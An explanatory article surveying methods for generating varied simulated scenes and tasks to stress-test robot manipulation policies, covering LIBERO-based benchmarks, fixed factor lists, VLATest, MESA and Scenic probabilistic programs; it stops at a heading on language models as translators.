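# Language-model generation of scenes and tasks for stress-testing robot policies

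## Robot policies, simulators and what a stress test measures

A robot policy is a trained program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and an instruction into movements. To stress-test a policy, researchers change the scene, the task or the wording of the instruction and check whether the robot still succeeds. Each change is called a variation. Most of this testing happens in simulation, because a real arm is slow, things break, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. For a long time people listed variations by hand or drew them at random from fixed ranges. Language models can now write them too, usually as code that builds a new scene in the simulator. A generator is any source of variations: a person, a random sampler, an optimiser or a language model.

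### What the policy takes in and puts out

Most of the policies under test are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which expressed robot actions as text. Developers take a model pretrained on web images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations, mostly recordings of a person steering the arm by remote control. The aim is for the model to use what it learned from the web about objects such as bowls and plates when it controls the robot.

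At each query, the VLA receives one or more camera images, the instruction, and the robot's state, such as its joint angles and how far open the gripper is. It returns a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the next query. In SmolVLA, a small open model, a chunk holds 50 actions of seven numbers each, according to *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026). Three of the numbers shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Chunks help because many VLAs compute only a few times a second, while the arm needs commands tens of times a second.

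Those seven numbers don't explain the movement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and they include neural networks with millions or billions of weights. A tester can only choose the inputs and see what the robot does.

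### Simulation and the success predicate

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every body in the scene and updates them in small time steps. At each step, MuJoCo, a widely used engine, computes the accelerations that follow from the current state and motor commands, then uses them to update the state. Contact is the hard part to compute. When a gripper closes on the rim of a bowl, the simulator has to calculate the friction and pressure at every touching point at once, and the usual formulations of this problem are NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly). MuJoCo allows contacts to be slightly soft, which reduces the problem to a convex optimisation that can be solved quickly. A simulated grasp therefore only approximates a real one. After some physics steps, the simulator draws new camera images, the policy returns new actions, and the loop repeats.

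A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene to success, failure or the time limit. Code scores each rollout. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a triple (l, e, G), where l is the instruction and e is the environment (the visual setting, the objects and where they start). G is the success predicate, a function that reads the simulator's state and returns 1 or 0. The rollout succeeds if G returns 1 at any step before time runs out.

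### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the simulated benchmark that most studies in this field alter. It runs on *robosuite* (2020), a simulation framework for robot learning that runs on MuJoCo. LIBERO has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and was originally designed to study robots that learn one task after another. Three of its suites have ten tasks each, and the tasks within each suite differ in only one way: where things are (Spatial), which object the robot must move (Object), or what it must do (Goal). Ten longer tasks form a fourth suite, Long. The other 90 tasks were meant for pretraining.

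Every task in LIBERO's Spatial suite ends with a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls that differ only in position, so "pick up the bowl next to the plate" refers to just one of them. LIBERO goals combine small predicates such as On(A, B), In(A, B) and Open(X), and the simulation stops once all of them hold. The goal for this task amounts to On(bowl 1, plate), so a robot that delivers bowl 2 fails. A robot can knock over everything else on the table and still succeed if it delivers bowl 1, because no predicate covers the other objects.

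The same words can also be paired with a different success predicate. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a real arm to grab the bowl next to the plate, and counted a success when the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. This is much easier than putting the bowl on the plate, so a failure count is hard to interpret without knowing the predicate used.

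The usual LIBERO test runs each of the forty tasks in the four suites from 50 stored starting states, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. The policy in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 1,967 of them, or 98.35%. Scores like this are now common. Kadam and Parsa list several between 97% and 99%, some from models with no robot pretraining.

The problem is that the test closely resembles the training. Zhou and colleagues point out that a LIBERO test task keeps the training task's instruction, visual setting, objects and success predicate, and only slightly changes the starting positions. In the scene file that Liu and colleagues print for one kitchen task, the bowl starts somewhere in a square five centimetres across, the plate starts in another square of the same size 25 centimetres away, and neither is rotated. A policy that has memorised one reaching motion can therefore do well on the test.

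Zhou and colleagues checked whether this happens. In a task about a bottle of salad dressing, they swapped the bottle for a can of soup, then removed it, then replaced the instruction with nonsense letters. The arm made nearly the same movement each time. When they moved the target object from its usual place, success for two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's distance units. Success for the stronger π0.5 fell to zero at about 0.4.

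Those are 2025 results, and policies have improved. On *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an altered version of the LIBERO benchmark, the best models now succeed about 84 to 86% of the time, according to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026). A policy's score on the standard tasks is still a poor guide to its score on the altered ones. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released policies on both benchmarks. Their scores fell within 1.58 percentage points of one another on the standard tasks but spread over 14.62 points on the altered scenes. The policy that came first on the standard tasks came fifth on the altered ones, so LIBERO score would have been a bad way to choose among these six, though six policies are too few to establish a general rule.

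### The bowl scene as a list of numbers

A tester has to describe a scene explicitly before altering it systematically. Zhao and colleagues describe each Spatial scene with 25 numbers. Fifteen cover the camera, light and colours, and the other ten are the x and y coordinates of five objects. The table uses this format for the bowl and the plate, and the changes in its third column are illustrative.

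| Part of the scene | Numbers | A change to this part alone | Does the instruction still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of five objects on the table | 10 | Bowl 1 moves 6 cm | Yes, if it stays beside the plate |
| Camera position and angle | 6 | Camera rises 10 cm | Yes |
| Light position | 3 | Light moves to the other side | Yes |
| Background colour of the table | 3 | Brown becomes white | Yes |
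| Colour of reflections | 3 | White becomes yellow | Yes |

The whole list is denoted θ, and its value for the standard scene is θ₀. If the tester moves bowl 1 by 6 cm, keeps the other numbers fixed, and the gripper goes to the old spot, then the change in the bowl's position probably caused the failure. If the tester moves the bowl 40 cm, it is no longer next to the plate. This breaks the task, so the rollout can't be used to judge the policy even if the robot fails. Some generators discard such scenes and others repair them. Zhao and colleagues shift the objects back by the smallest amount that restores the relation.

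Changing one of the 25 numbers at a time, with ten settings for each, takes only 250 scenes, and the results are easy to interpret. But this method misses every failure that needs two changes together, such as a moved bowl under a moved camera. The full set of 10²⁵ combinations is too large to run, and even that would leave out scenes with a cloth over the bowl or a second plate on the table, because no setting of the 25 numbers produces them.

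### Failure rates from a handful of rollouts

The failure rate of a policy in a scene is the share of its rollouts that fail:

F(θ) = failed rollouts ÷ all rollouts in scene θ

Rollouts of one scene can differ because many policies start from random noise when they compute an action. Zhao and colleagues run four rollouts per scene during their search, so the measured failure rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the policy's true failure rate in the bowl scene is 30%, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four rollouts succeed and the scene looks perfectly safe. Comparisons between scenes are even less reliable. If two scenes have true failure rates of 40% and 60%, the easier one will look at least as hard as the harder one about 41% of the time with four rollouts each.

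More rollouts per scene would make each measurement more precise, but fewer scenes could be tested with the same total. Zhao and colleagues allow each method 3,200 rollouts when they compare how many failures the methods find. That is enough for 800 scenes at four rollouts each, or 64 scenes at 50 each, the number the standard LIBERO test uses per task. A search for failures generally does better with many rough measurements than with a few precise ones, provided someone re-tests the interesting scenes afterwards.

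Four failures out of four are also ambiguous, because the policy may be bad at the scene or the bowl may be out of reach. Only feasible failures, meaning failures on tasks the robot could physically have completed, count against the policy. A single success in four shows that the task is feasible, which is why Zhao and colleagues set the failure rate to zero whenever every rollout fails. This rule also discards feasible scenes that the policy always fails, which are arguably the ones a tester would most like to know about.

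### Training data, benchmarks and stress tests

Researchers generate scenes for three different purposes, and papers often mix them.

Scenes for training have to yield examples worth copying. Variety helps, but a scene that nobody can solve is useless. Domain randomization, which draws simulator settings at random from ranges fixed in advance, is used for training, among other purposes. Training can involve a large number of simulated trajectories. Kadam and Parsa report that one recent model, Qwen-VLA, used 7.2 million.

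A benchmark estimates a policy's average performance over a stated population of scenes, and it should use the same scenes for every policy. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeded on 80.4% of the most mildly altered LIBERO scenes and 53.3% of the most severely altered ones, so its overall score depends on how many scenes of each kind the benchmark's designers included.

In a stress test the object is to find failures, and an average is beside the point. Corso and colleagues separate three problems that are easy to run together:

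- Falsification: find any disturbance that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the disturbances that cause failure, find the most probable one.
- Failure probability estimation: work out how often the system will fail.

The last of these is really a benchmark question. The middle one is the aim of adaptive stress testing, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, 2020) describes for autonomous systems. The method is appealing because no other failure is more likely than the one it finds. But both problems need a model of how probable each disturbance is, and for the bowl that would mean knowing how often bowls sit in each position on real tables. Without such a model, a stress test can show that a failure exists but not how common it is.

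Suppose the policy fails only when bowl 1 lies in a narrow strip covering 1% of the allowed positions. A tester who samples 1,000 positions evenly will see about ten failures and report a rate of 1%. A search algorithm that finds the strip might return 300 scenes, every one a failure. Both results are correct, but summarizing the second as "fails in 100% of generated scenes" would be badly misleading. Zhao and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of standard rollouts and 38% of those in scenes from their own search. The second figure reflects how good the search is at finding hard scenes as well as how weak the policy is. They also train on successful rollouts from these scenes, so the same collection is used to find failures, measure performance and train the policy. They hold back a fifth of the scenes for evaluation, which keeps the policy from being tested on scenes it trained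 on, but the held-back scenes were still picked for being hard.

### Where the variations should come from

Researchers disagree about the best source of variations. Some work through a fixed list of factors, such as camera angle and lighting. Others write a program that defines a probability distribution over scenes and sample from it. Some use numerical search, which chooses the next parameter values based on the failures found so far, and others alter simulated copies of real scenes. A newer group has a language model invent the scene, the task and the success predicate. Language models can propose changes that no list of 25 numbers contains, such as the cloth over the bowl, but they learned from what people have written, and people tend to write about situations that come readily to mind. The central question is whether the models' variations expose failures that matter on working robots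 or mostly repeat what was easy to imagine anyway.

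## Varying a fixed list of factors

The simplest way to generate test scenes is to vary a fixed list of factors. People choose factors that might make a robot fail, such as the camera angle or the number of objects on the table, and set a range for each. A program then draws values from those ranges. The method is unimaginative, but other laboratories can rerun the same scenes, every policy can be given the same test, and testers know what changed when a policy fails.

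The results are also stable. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, redrew LIBERO's starting positions from the benchmark's own generator and ran three policies for 10,000 rollouts each. Every success rate changed by less than one percentage point. Identical scenes also make small differences between policies easier to detect, because a tester can compare outcomes scene by scene. Most papers publish only an average, so readers can't make this comparison. From those averages, Jiang and colleagues could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO.

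### Random ranges, from training to testing

Domain randomization began as a training method. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector for real tables using only simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. They expected that a network trained on enough varied tables would handle a real one as another variation. Most of the simulated scenes looked nothing like a real room, but the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In a stress test, the policy instead trains on ordinary scenes, and the tester draws random ones to find what makes it fail.

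Someone still has to set the ranges, which must be wide enough to cover real-world conditions but narrow enough for the robot to learn. Engineers used to tune them by hand. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 instead in DrEureka, a 2024 system. They trained a first policy in simulation, then changed one physical setting at a time, such as friction, to find the values at which the policy still worked. Given those limits, GPT-4 chose the ranges for the final training. One of the resulting policies let a four-legged robot balance on a yoga ball. This was a small early step toward letting a language model direct the variation, since GPT-4 only picked numbers for settings already on the list.

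### Choosing the factors

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) draws up the list systematically, by classifying changes according to whether they affect the picture the policy sees, the instruction it receives, or the movement a perfect policy would make. A change must affect at least one of these, so there are seven possible combinations. The table applies them to the task of putting a black bowl on a plate.

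| What the change affects | Example |
|---|---|
| Picture | The table turns from brown to white |
| Instruction | "Grab" replaces "pick up" |
| Movement | The bowl is heavier but looks the same |
| Picture and movement | The bowl starts 6 cm further left |
| Instruction and movement | The bowl must go in a drawer that was already in the scene |
| Picture and instruction | The bowl is red, and the instruction says "red" |
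| All three | A mug replaces the bowl, and the instruction asks for the mug |

The seven categories contain 22 narrower axes, such as camera viewpoint or object pose, and each axis includes specific factors. Gao and colleagues took the axes from earlier papers and accept that there may be others.

Their own benchmark used four tasks on a real robot, including "put carrot on plate", and only the 13 axes that made sense for those tasks. This gave 55 altered conditions plus the four originals. Testing three policies five times in each condition took 885 trials. Running a full list on real hardware is impractical, so it helps to know which tests can stand in for others. Policies that did well on one picture-only axis tended to do well on the rest (an average correlation of 0.84), but for the instruction-only axes the correlation was −0.07. A tester can therefore run fewer tests of colours and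 backgrounds, but a policy that copes with rephrasing may still fail when someone describes an object by its colour.

### Four steps to a random scene

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, automated the drawing of scenes. Their program borrows from fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program random inputs until something breaks. It has ten settings: the type, position and orientation of the target objects; the same three for the distractors, plus their number; the brightness of the light; and the position and orientation of the camera. It builds a scene as follows:

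1. Draw the target objects at random, check that the task makes sense for them, and place them at least a set distance apart.
2. Add distractors in random positions.
3. Change the brightness by a random factor.
4. Move and turn the camera slightly, keeping the whole scene in view.

A tester can switch off any of the last three steps to study the others separately.

The check in step 1 keeps the test fair. Without it, a random draw could require the robot to balance an apple on a ball or put one inside a Coke can. Wang and colleagues listed the invalid objects by hand for the two tasks where this happens. This is practical for a small collection, but 100 objects make 9,900 ordered pairs, and someone has to judge each new object against all the old ones.

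The study generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and ran seven policies on them, for a total of 78,604 rollouts. The rollouts took a little over 580 GPU hours, or about 27 seconds each. Extra distractors, new lighting, a moved camera and unfamiliar objects all hurt performance. The newest policy tested dates from June 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

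Fei and colleagues applied the same approach to the forty standard LIBERO tasks, with seven factors divided into 21 components. They tested ten policies: OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. The policies succeeded between 76.5% and 97.6% of the time on the unaltered tasks. The table shows how far success rates fell, in percentage points, when one factor changed.

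| Factor | What changes | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the main camera | 62.1 | 19.1 (π0-fast) | 90.9 (UniVLA) |
| Robot | Joint angles of the arm at the start | 60.1 | 44.9 (UniVLA) | 87.6 (π0) |
| Noise | Blur, fog and distortion in the image | 39.8 | 9.7 (π0-fast) | 70.3 (Nora) |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 29.7 | 15.2 (π0-fast) | 60.9 (UniVLA) |
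| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 29.6 | 6.0 (OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites) | 72.1 (OpenVLA) |
| Language | A language model rewrites the instruction | 25.3 | 14.0 (OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites) | 49.7 (OpenVLA) |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 23.1 | 2.8 (OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera) | 64.6 (WorldVLA) |

The order of the rows depends partly on how far each factor was varied. Fei and colleagues moved the camera to as much as twice its normal distance and swung it 15° to 75° around the scene. These are large changes, and smaller ones would probably have put the camera lower in the table. The results show that these camera changes hurt performance more than these lighting changes, but not that cameras matter more than lighting in general.

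Comparisons within a row are easier to trust. The standard OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera scored almost as well on the ordinary tasks (95.3% against 97.1%), but moving the main camera cut its success rate to 16.8%, against 59.7% for the standard version. Few other kinds of test would show so directly which part of the robot made the difference.

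A small drop in success can be misleading, because the policy may be ignoring the factor that was varied. Rewriting the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT because the policy was barely using them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero.

#### Two changes at once

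Testing one factor at a time also makes policies look safer than they are. Suppose a policy's success rate is s₀ in the normal scene, s₁ with a moved camera and s₂ with a noisy image. If each change removes its own fixed share of the successes, the rate with both changes should be:

s₁ × s₂ ÷ s₀

For OpenVLA-OFT, the predicted rate is 59.7 × 76.7 ÷ 97.1, or about 47%. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction with a covariance, which is negative exactly when the true rate is below this prediction. They tested pairs drawn from six of the factors, with 2,000 rollouts per pair. The covariance was consistently negative, so the combinations were harder than predicted from the single changes.

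#### Difficulty levels

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks, threw out those that all or most policies could solve, and kept 10,030. They then ran four of the policies on each task and assigned it a level by how many solved it, from Level 1 (all four) to Level 5 (none). These levels are easy to compute, but a Level 5 label doesn't distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones. The filtering also makes the benchmark harder than an unfiltered sample from the same ranges, so its average is a poor guide to how often a policy would fail under random changes.

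Another problem is that developers can train on the factors in a published list. Fei and colleagues did so themselves, retraining OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from altered scenes that did not overlap with the test. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose, which the training scenes did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. A high score on a published list may therefore show mostly that the developers trained on those factors.

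### Memorised scenes or unfamiliar ones?

LIBERO-PRO uses a shorter list. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), its official protocol has four kinds of change: the objects, their positions, the wording and the task itself. The paper runs each change 20 times on each of the ten tasks in each LIBERO suite. Each reported score is therefore based on 200 rollouts, which leaves a margin of about seven points either way when a policy succeeds half the time. Changing the task is a useful addition because a policy can no longer succeed by repeating a memorised movement.

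Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIBERO-PRO that standard scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation. Jiang and colleagues object that the altered scenes lie outside the range of the training data. A policy might fail there because it memorised its training scenes, or because it learned a real skill that doesn't generalise that far. A drop in the score doesn't show which explanation is correct, and each requires a different remedy.

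Jiang and colleagues stayed inside the training range to look for overfitting alone. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, varies the positions of its blocks during training but fixes them in the test. When the researchers varied them in the test too, the policy X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks out of five, down from 4.17. Two other policies completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer tasks. The policies had trained on positions from this range, so unfamiliar scenes can't explain the drops.

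A small policy built for LIBERO, with about 90 million parameters, received a task number instead of a language instruction. It still scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark whose objects and scenes vary much more, it reached about 60%, while the best published policy scored about 96%. A high LIBERO score is therefore no evidence that a policy understands instructions, though a policy that does understand them will score well too. I find this result more convincing than the drops on altered scenes, because the policy never received instructions and still scored well.

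### Changes that pile up

Each test in LIBERO-Plus changes one factor, but a real kitchen can differ from the training scenes in many ways at once. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore accumulates changes over five levels. Level 1 shifts the objects slightly, and Level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with a distractor. Level 4 adds new colours, textures and unfamiliar objects, and Level 5 also rewords the instruction. *LIBERO-X* tests five policies after training them on 2,520 new human demonstrations covering 600 tasks.

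| Level | Average success of five policies | Best policy (π0.5) | Share of the previous level's average lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 65.2% | – |
| 2 | 29.6% | 53.2% | 25% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 36.0% | 43% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 24.1% | 32% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 18.0% | 28% |

Rewording, the last change added, removed 28% of the remaining successes, a slightly larger share than the bigger shifts in position removed at Level 2. Wang and colleagues call this drop modest because it is only about three percentage points, but few successes were left by then. The order in which designers add the changes therefore affects how serious each one looks.

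The time limit also lowers the scores, because some robots could complete the task but are too slow. A policy gets 1.1 times as long as the average human operator took, and raising the limit increases success until it reaches about 1.3 times the human average.

One comparison gives some evidence on whether training on one list of factors helps with another. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% at Level 1 after training on the LIBERO-X demonstrations, but 0.9% after training on the much larger LIBERO-Plus set. Wang and colleagues credit the greater variety of movements in the LIBERO-X data. They may be right, but that data also came from the same family of scenes and tasks as the test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

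### Hiding the task from the camera

If a scene contains one bowl and one plate, a policy can guess the task without reading the instruction. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to prevent this. Each task is built from a skeleton, a short Python class that defines which objects the task needs, how the scene begins and what counts as success. One skeleton covers every task of the form "put X in or on Y". A program fills in the objects and writes many scene files, each with its own layout and distractors.

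The program chooses distractors that make other tasks plausible. For the task "put the fish on the plate", it looks for another object that goes on a plate in some training task and might add a lemon. It then looks for another destination for an object already present and might add a pan, because "put the fish in the pan" is also a training task. It alternates between these two steps until the table is full enough. The picture then fits at least three tasks, and the policy can tell which one to do only from the instruction.

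This also lets Wilcox and colleagues separate misunderstanding from clumsiness. They record how often the policy completes the right task (S) and how often it completes one of the distractor tasks (D), and define the language following rate as:

L = S ÷ (S + D)

A policy that often drops objects has a low S but can still have a high L. On familiar tasks with one arm, π0.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and an L of 87.6%, so most of its failures were attempts that completed no task. With kinds of objects it had never trained on, success fell to 26.4% and L to 44.1%, which means it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. As a check, the researchers replaced its instructions with random ones from the benchmark, and success fell sharply, as expected if the task can't be inferred from the picture alone.

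π0.5 was the best of the seven trained policies, averaging 52.0% with one arm and 48.7% with two. Wilcox and colleagues also let GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model with no training on the benchmark, steer the two-armed robot through tool calls. It succeeded on 52.4% of the tasks with unfamiliar objects, twice the rate of the best trained policy. It was far too slow for real use, but its successes show that many of these tasks are feasible and that the trained policies' failures on them are real ones.

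### Failures that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that a list contains only the factors someone thought to include. For example, Fei and colleagues compared six earlier benchmarks and found that only one varied the robot's starting pose; VLATest was among the five that did not. Yet changing the starting pose lowered policies' scores by about 60 points, almost as much as changing the camera. MESA keeps the camera fixed to save training time, so it can't test for the largest weakness in the LIBERO-Plus results.

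Even if the seven categories of Gao and colleagues leave nothing out, someone still has to think of each specific change to include it in a test. For example, a cloth over the bowl fits the scheme because it changes the picture and the movement, but a test designer might not think of it.

Finding a new kind of failure is a separate job from measuring it, and a fixed list is useful for measuring. Once someone notices that the starting pose matters, it can be added to the list with a range, and every laboratory can measure it in the same way. An open-ended generator usually changes several things at once, so when it produces a failure, a tester still needs controlled changes to find the cause. Existing lists also still make good policies fail, as the 18% result at the top level of LIBERO-X shows.

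That last point applies less than it did, because the best models now pass most of LIBERO-Plus and developers can train for whatever a list contains. A fixed list remains the best way to compare policies and trace a known weakness, but it is poor for discovering new ones. Separate ranges also make it awkward to describe a scene whose parts depend on one another, such as one where a bowl has to stay next to a plate.

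## Describing a range of scenes as a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program is code with random choices in it, so each run can give a different result. If the result is a scene, a short program can describe a range of scenes, including ones whose parts depend on one another. For example, a single line can put a bowl just left of a plate, wherever the program puts the plate.

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known language of this kind, also called Scenic, to test the vision systems of self-driving cars. The paper points out that if a tester samples the positions and directions of 12 cars independently, some cars will face sideways and others will overlap. Its program for bumper-to-bumper traffic avoids both problems in about 20 lines.

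The program specifies which scenes can occur and how often. A reviewer can read it, notice, for example, that the bowl never starts more than 5 cm from the plate, and change that limit. A sampler can then generate any number of scenes with little computation. If a language model is used, it only translates a person's description into code, and does so once. When a model instead writes every scene separately, the tester has to infer from the scenes what the model left out.

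Programs also help testers diagnose failures. A tester can write the failed scene as a program with every number fixed, then vary one feature at a time to see which ones matter. Fremont and colleagues did this with an image that a car detector got wrong. They traced the error to a gap in the training images and filled it, and the detector improved on its original test set as well. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses *Scenic* programs to search labelled data for matching scenes instead of generating new ones.

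### A tabletop program, line by line

The program below is an illustration in Scenic's style and doesn't come from a published benchmark. It describes scenes for the bowl-and-plate task, with a second, identical bowl as the distractor. It assumes a library called `tabletop` that defines the arm, plate and bowl. Distances are in metres.

```
model tabletop
table = RectangularRegion((0, 0), 0, 1.0, 0.8)
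workspace = Workspace(table)
param brightness = Range(0.6, 1.4)

ego = new Arm at (0, -0.3)
plate = new Plate in table
bowl1 = new Bowl left of plate by Range(0.01, 0.05)
bowl2 = new Bowl in table

require (distance from bowl2 to plate) > 0.3
require[0.5] (distance from ego to bowl2) < (distance from ego to bowl1)
```

**Objects.** Each `new` creates an object from a class, which supplies default values for anything the programmer leaves out. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving library in which a car with no further details gets a random point on a road and faces the direction of traffic. `ego` names the object that serves as the scene's reference point, here the robot arm.

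**Spatial relations.** The line for `bowl1` leaves a gap of 1 to 5 cm between the edges of the bowl and the plate. To place the bowl, Scenic needs the plate's position and the widths of both objects, so it works out which values to compute first. If two objects depend on each other, it reports an error.

**Random values.** `Range` draws a value uniformly from an interval, and `in table` a position uniformly over the table. Scenic can also draw from normal distributions and weighted lists. Once the program has drawn a value, every later line uses that same value, so the bowl can depend on the plate.

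Scenic has three built-in hard requirements: objects must stay inside the workspace, not overlap, and be visible from the ego object. The first `require` line adds a fourth, which keeps the second bowl at least 30 cm from the plate so that "the bowl next to the plate" still refers to only one bowl.

The last line is a soft requirement that the wrong bowl be nearer the arm than the right one in at least half the scenes. A policy that always grabs the closest bowl will fail in those scenes. Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it. If the condition would hold in 20% of scenes without the requirement, adding the requirement raises that to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%.

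Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws all the random values, checks the requirements, and if any requirement fails, discards the whole scene and starts again.

Such a program is harder to read than it looks because its requirements change the distribution in ways that no single line shows. For example, accepted scenes have the plate near the edge of the table more often than they would if it were equally likely to be anywhere, as the line `in table` suggests. A plate in the middle rules out about a third of the surface for the second bowl, while a plate near a corner rules out much less, so Scenic rejects more scenes with a central plate. UCSC OSPO, the open-source office at the University of California, Santa Cruz, acknowledges in a proposal for a tool to draw these distributions that it can be hard to interpret what they represent. A tester should probably plot a few hundred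 samples before trusting the code.

### The cost of rejection

If a share a of the draws meets every requirement, the average number of draws per valid scene is:

1 ÷ a

If 5% of draws are valid, getting a valid scene takes 20 draws on average, and about one scene in twenty takes more than 60. The probabilities of independent requirements multiply, so three requirements that each hold in 37% of draws all hold in only about 5%.

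Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ProbRobScene*, counted how many scenes a sampler rejected when generating a robot-arm scene with two arms, two trays, a cube and a camera. When the sampler checked every spatial relation only after generating a scene, it rejected an average of 212.85 scenes for each one it kept. About half of the rejections were due to objects in the wrong relative position, and most of the rest were due to collisions.

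Their own sampler first works out the allowed region. A relation such as "in front of the table" confines an object to one side of a flat boundary, so several relations together confine it to a convex region, written as Ax ≤ b. The sampler starts from a point inside the region, draws a line through it in a random direction, and jumps to a random point on the part of the line inside the region. After enough jumps, every point in the region is equally likely. The sampler still has to reject scenes in which objects collide, but it rejected none in the experiment.

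Scenic takes a milder approach and, before drawing samples, removes parts of the space that cannot produce a valid scene. If a bowl with a radius of 6 cm must fit entirely on the 1.0 by 0.8 m table, its centre has to stay at least 6 cm from every edge, which excludes about a quarter of the surface. Fremont and colleagues found that this kind of pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. Among their programs, the reasonable ones needed at most a few hundred samples, or a few seconds, per scene.

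Rejecting bad layouts usually adds little time to robot testing. Scenic rejects them before the rollout begins, and VLATest's rollouts took about 27 seconds each. Requirements on events during a simulation, such as a person staying out of the robot's way, add much more time because Scenic can only discard a run after simulating part of it. In the worst case, the requirements contradict one another and the sampler never finishes unless someone has set a limit.

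Other methods can produce a valid scene with less computation than rejection sampling. A tester could repair misplaced objects, as Zhao and colleagues do, but random draws repaired this way would cluster at the edge of the allowed area. In *scenario orchestration*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a description of a driving situation into constraints and pass them to an off-the-shelf solver. Rejection sampling discards more draws, but it samples from exactly the distribution that the program defines.

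### From roads to robot arms

Most work with Scenic still concerns driving. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) uses it to specify ranges for settings such as a car's target speed and braking force. Using Scenic for robot arms requires connecting it to a different simulator and describing scenes in three dimensions, since a bowl and the plate under it occupy the same position when seen from above.

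Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley (2021), in *GzScenic*, built the link to Gazebo, a general-purpose robot simulator. Scenic's driving library can define cars and roads once for everybody, but Gazebo users might need tractors or warehouse shelves. GzScenic therefore creates the definitions automatically, in three steps:

1. The user lists the Gazebo models that may appear. GzScenic reads the shape of each one and computes its length and width.
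2. Scenic uses these sizes to sample a layout.
3. GzScenic converts the layout into files that Gazebo can load. It writes a separate list for things that aren't physical objects in the scene, such as the points the robot should visit.

Their example is a pick-and-place area for Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, containing two tables, a bookshelf and a lamp. The user still has to write the code that gives the robot its task. Scenic at that time treated every object as a flat rectangle, so to put a cube on a table, the programmer had to allow the two to collide and then set the cube's height by hand. Scenic also treated a hoop as a solid square, so nothing could go inside it.

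*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) removed this limit by adding full 3D shapes and exact collision checks. An interface now also connects Scenic to robosuite, the framework LIBERO is built on. *Introducing Scenic-RoboSuite Interface* (Mandi, 2025) describes the start of this work, a student project mentored by two of Scenic's developers. By July the interface could run a pick-and-place task, and in September UCSC OSPO announced a first prototype ready for testing. In principle, a tester could now write Scenic programs for LIBERO-style scenes, but the tool is still new.

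The few published tests on robots found failures. *Scenic for ROS*, a 2024 ROSCon talk, describes a Toyota support robot that had to move along a corridor with chairs in it to fetch a bottle of water. The robot failed to avoid the chairs when it moved backwards.

Innes and Ramamoorthy ran a conventional controller, not a learned policy, in 100 sampled scenes in which two arms had to pass a cube from one tray to the other. It succeeded in 74. In 13 scenes its estimate of the cube's position was wrong because an arm hid the cube or part of it lay outside the camera's view. In eight it found no path to the cube, and in five it gripped badly because the cube was against a corner of the tray.

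Not all 26 are feasible failures. If a cube is too far away for the arm to reach, the fault is in the scene program, and if the only camera can't see the cube, many other controllers would fail too. Only the five bad grips clearly count against the robot. The test was still useful because it showed the designers where their description of the workspace was too broad.

### Language models as translators

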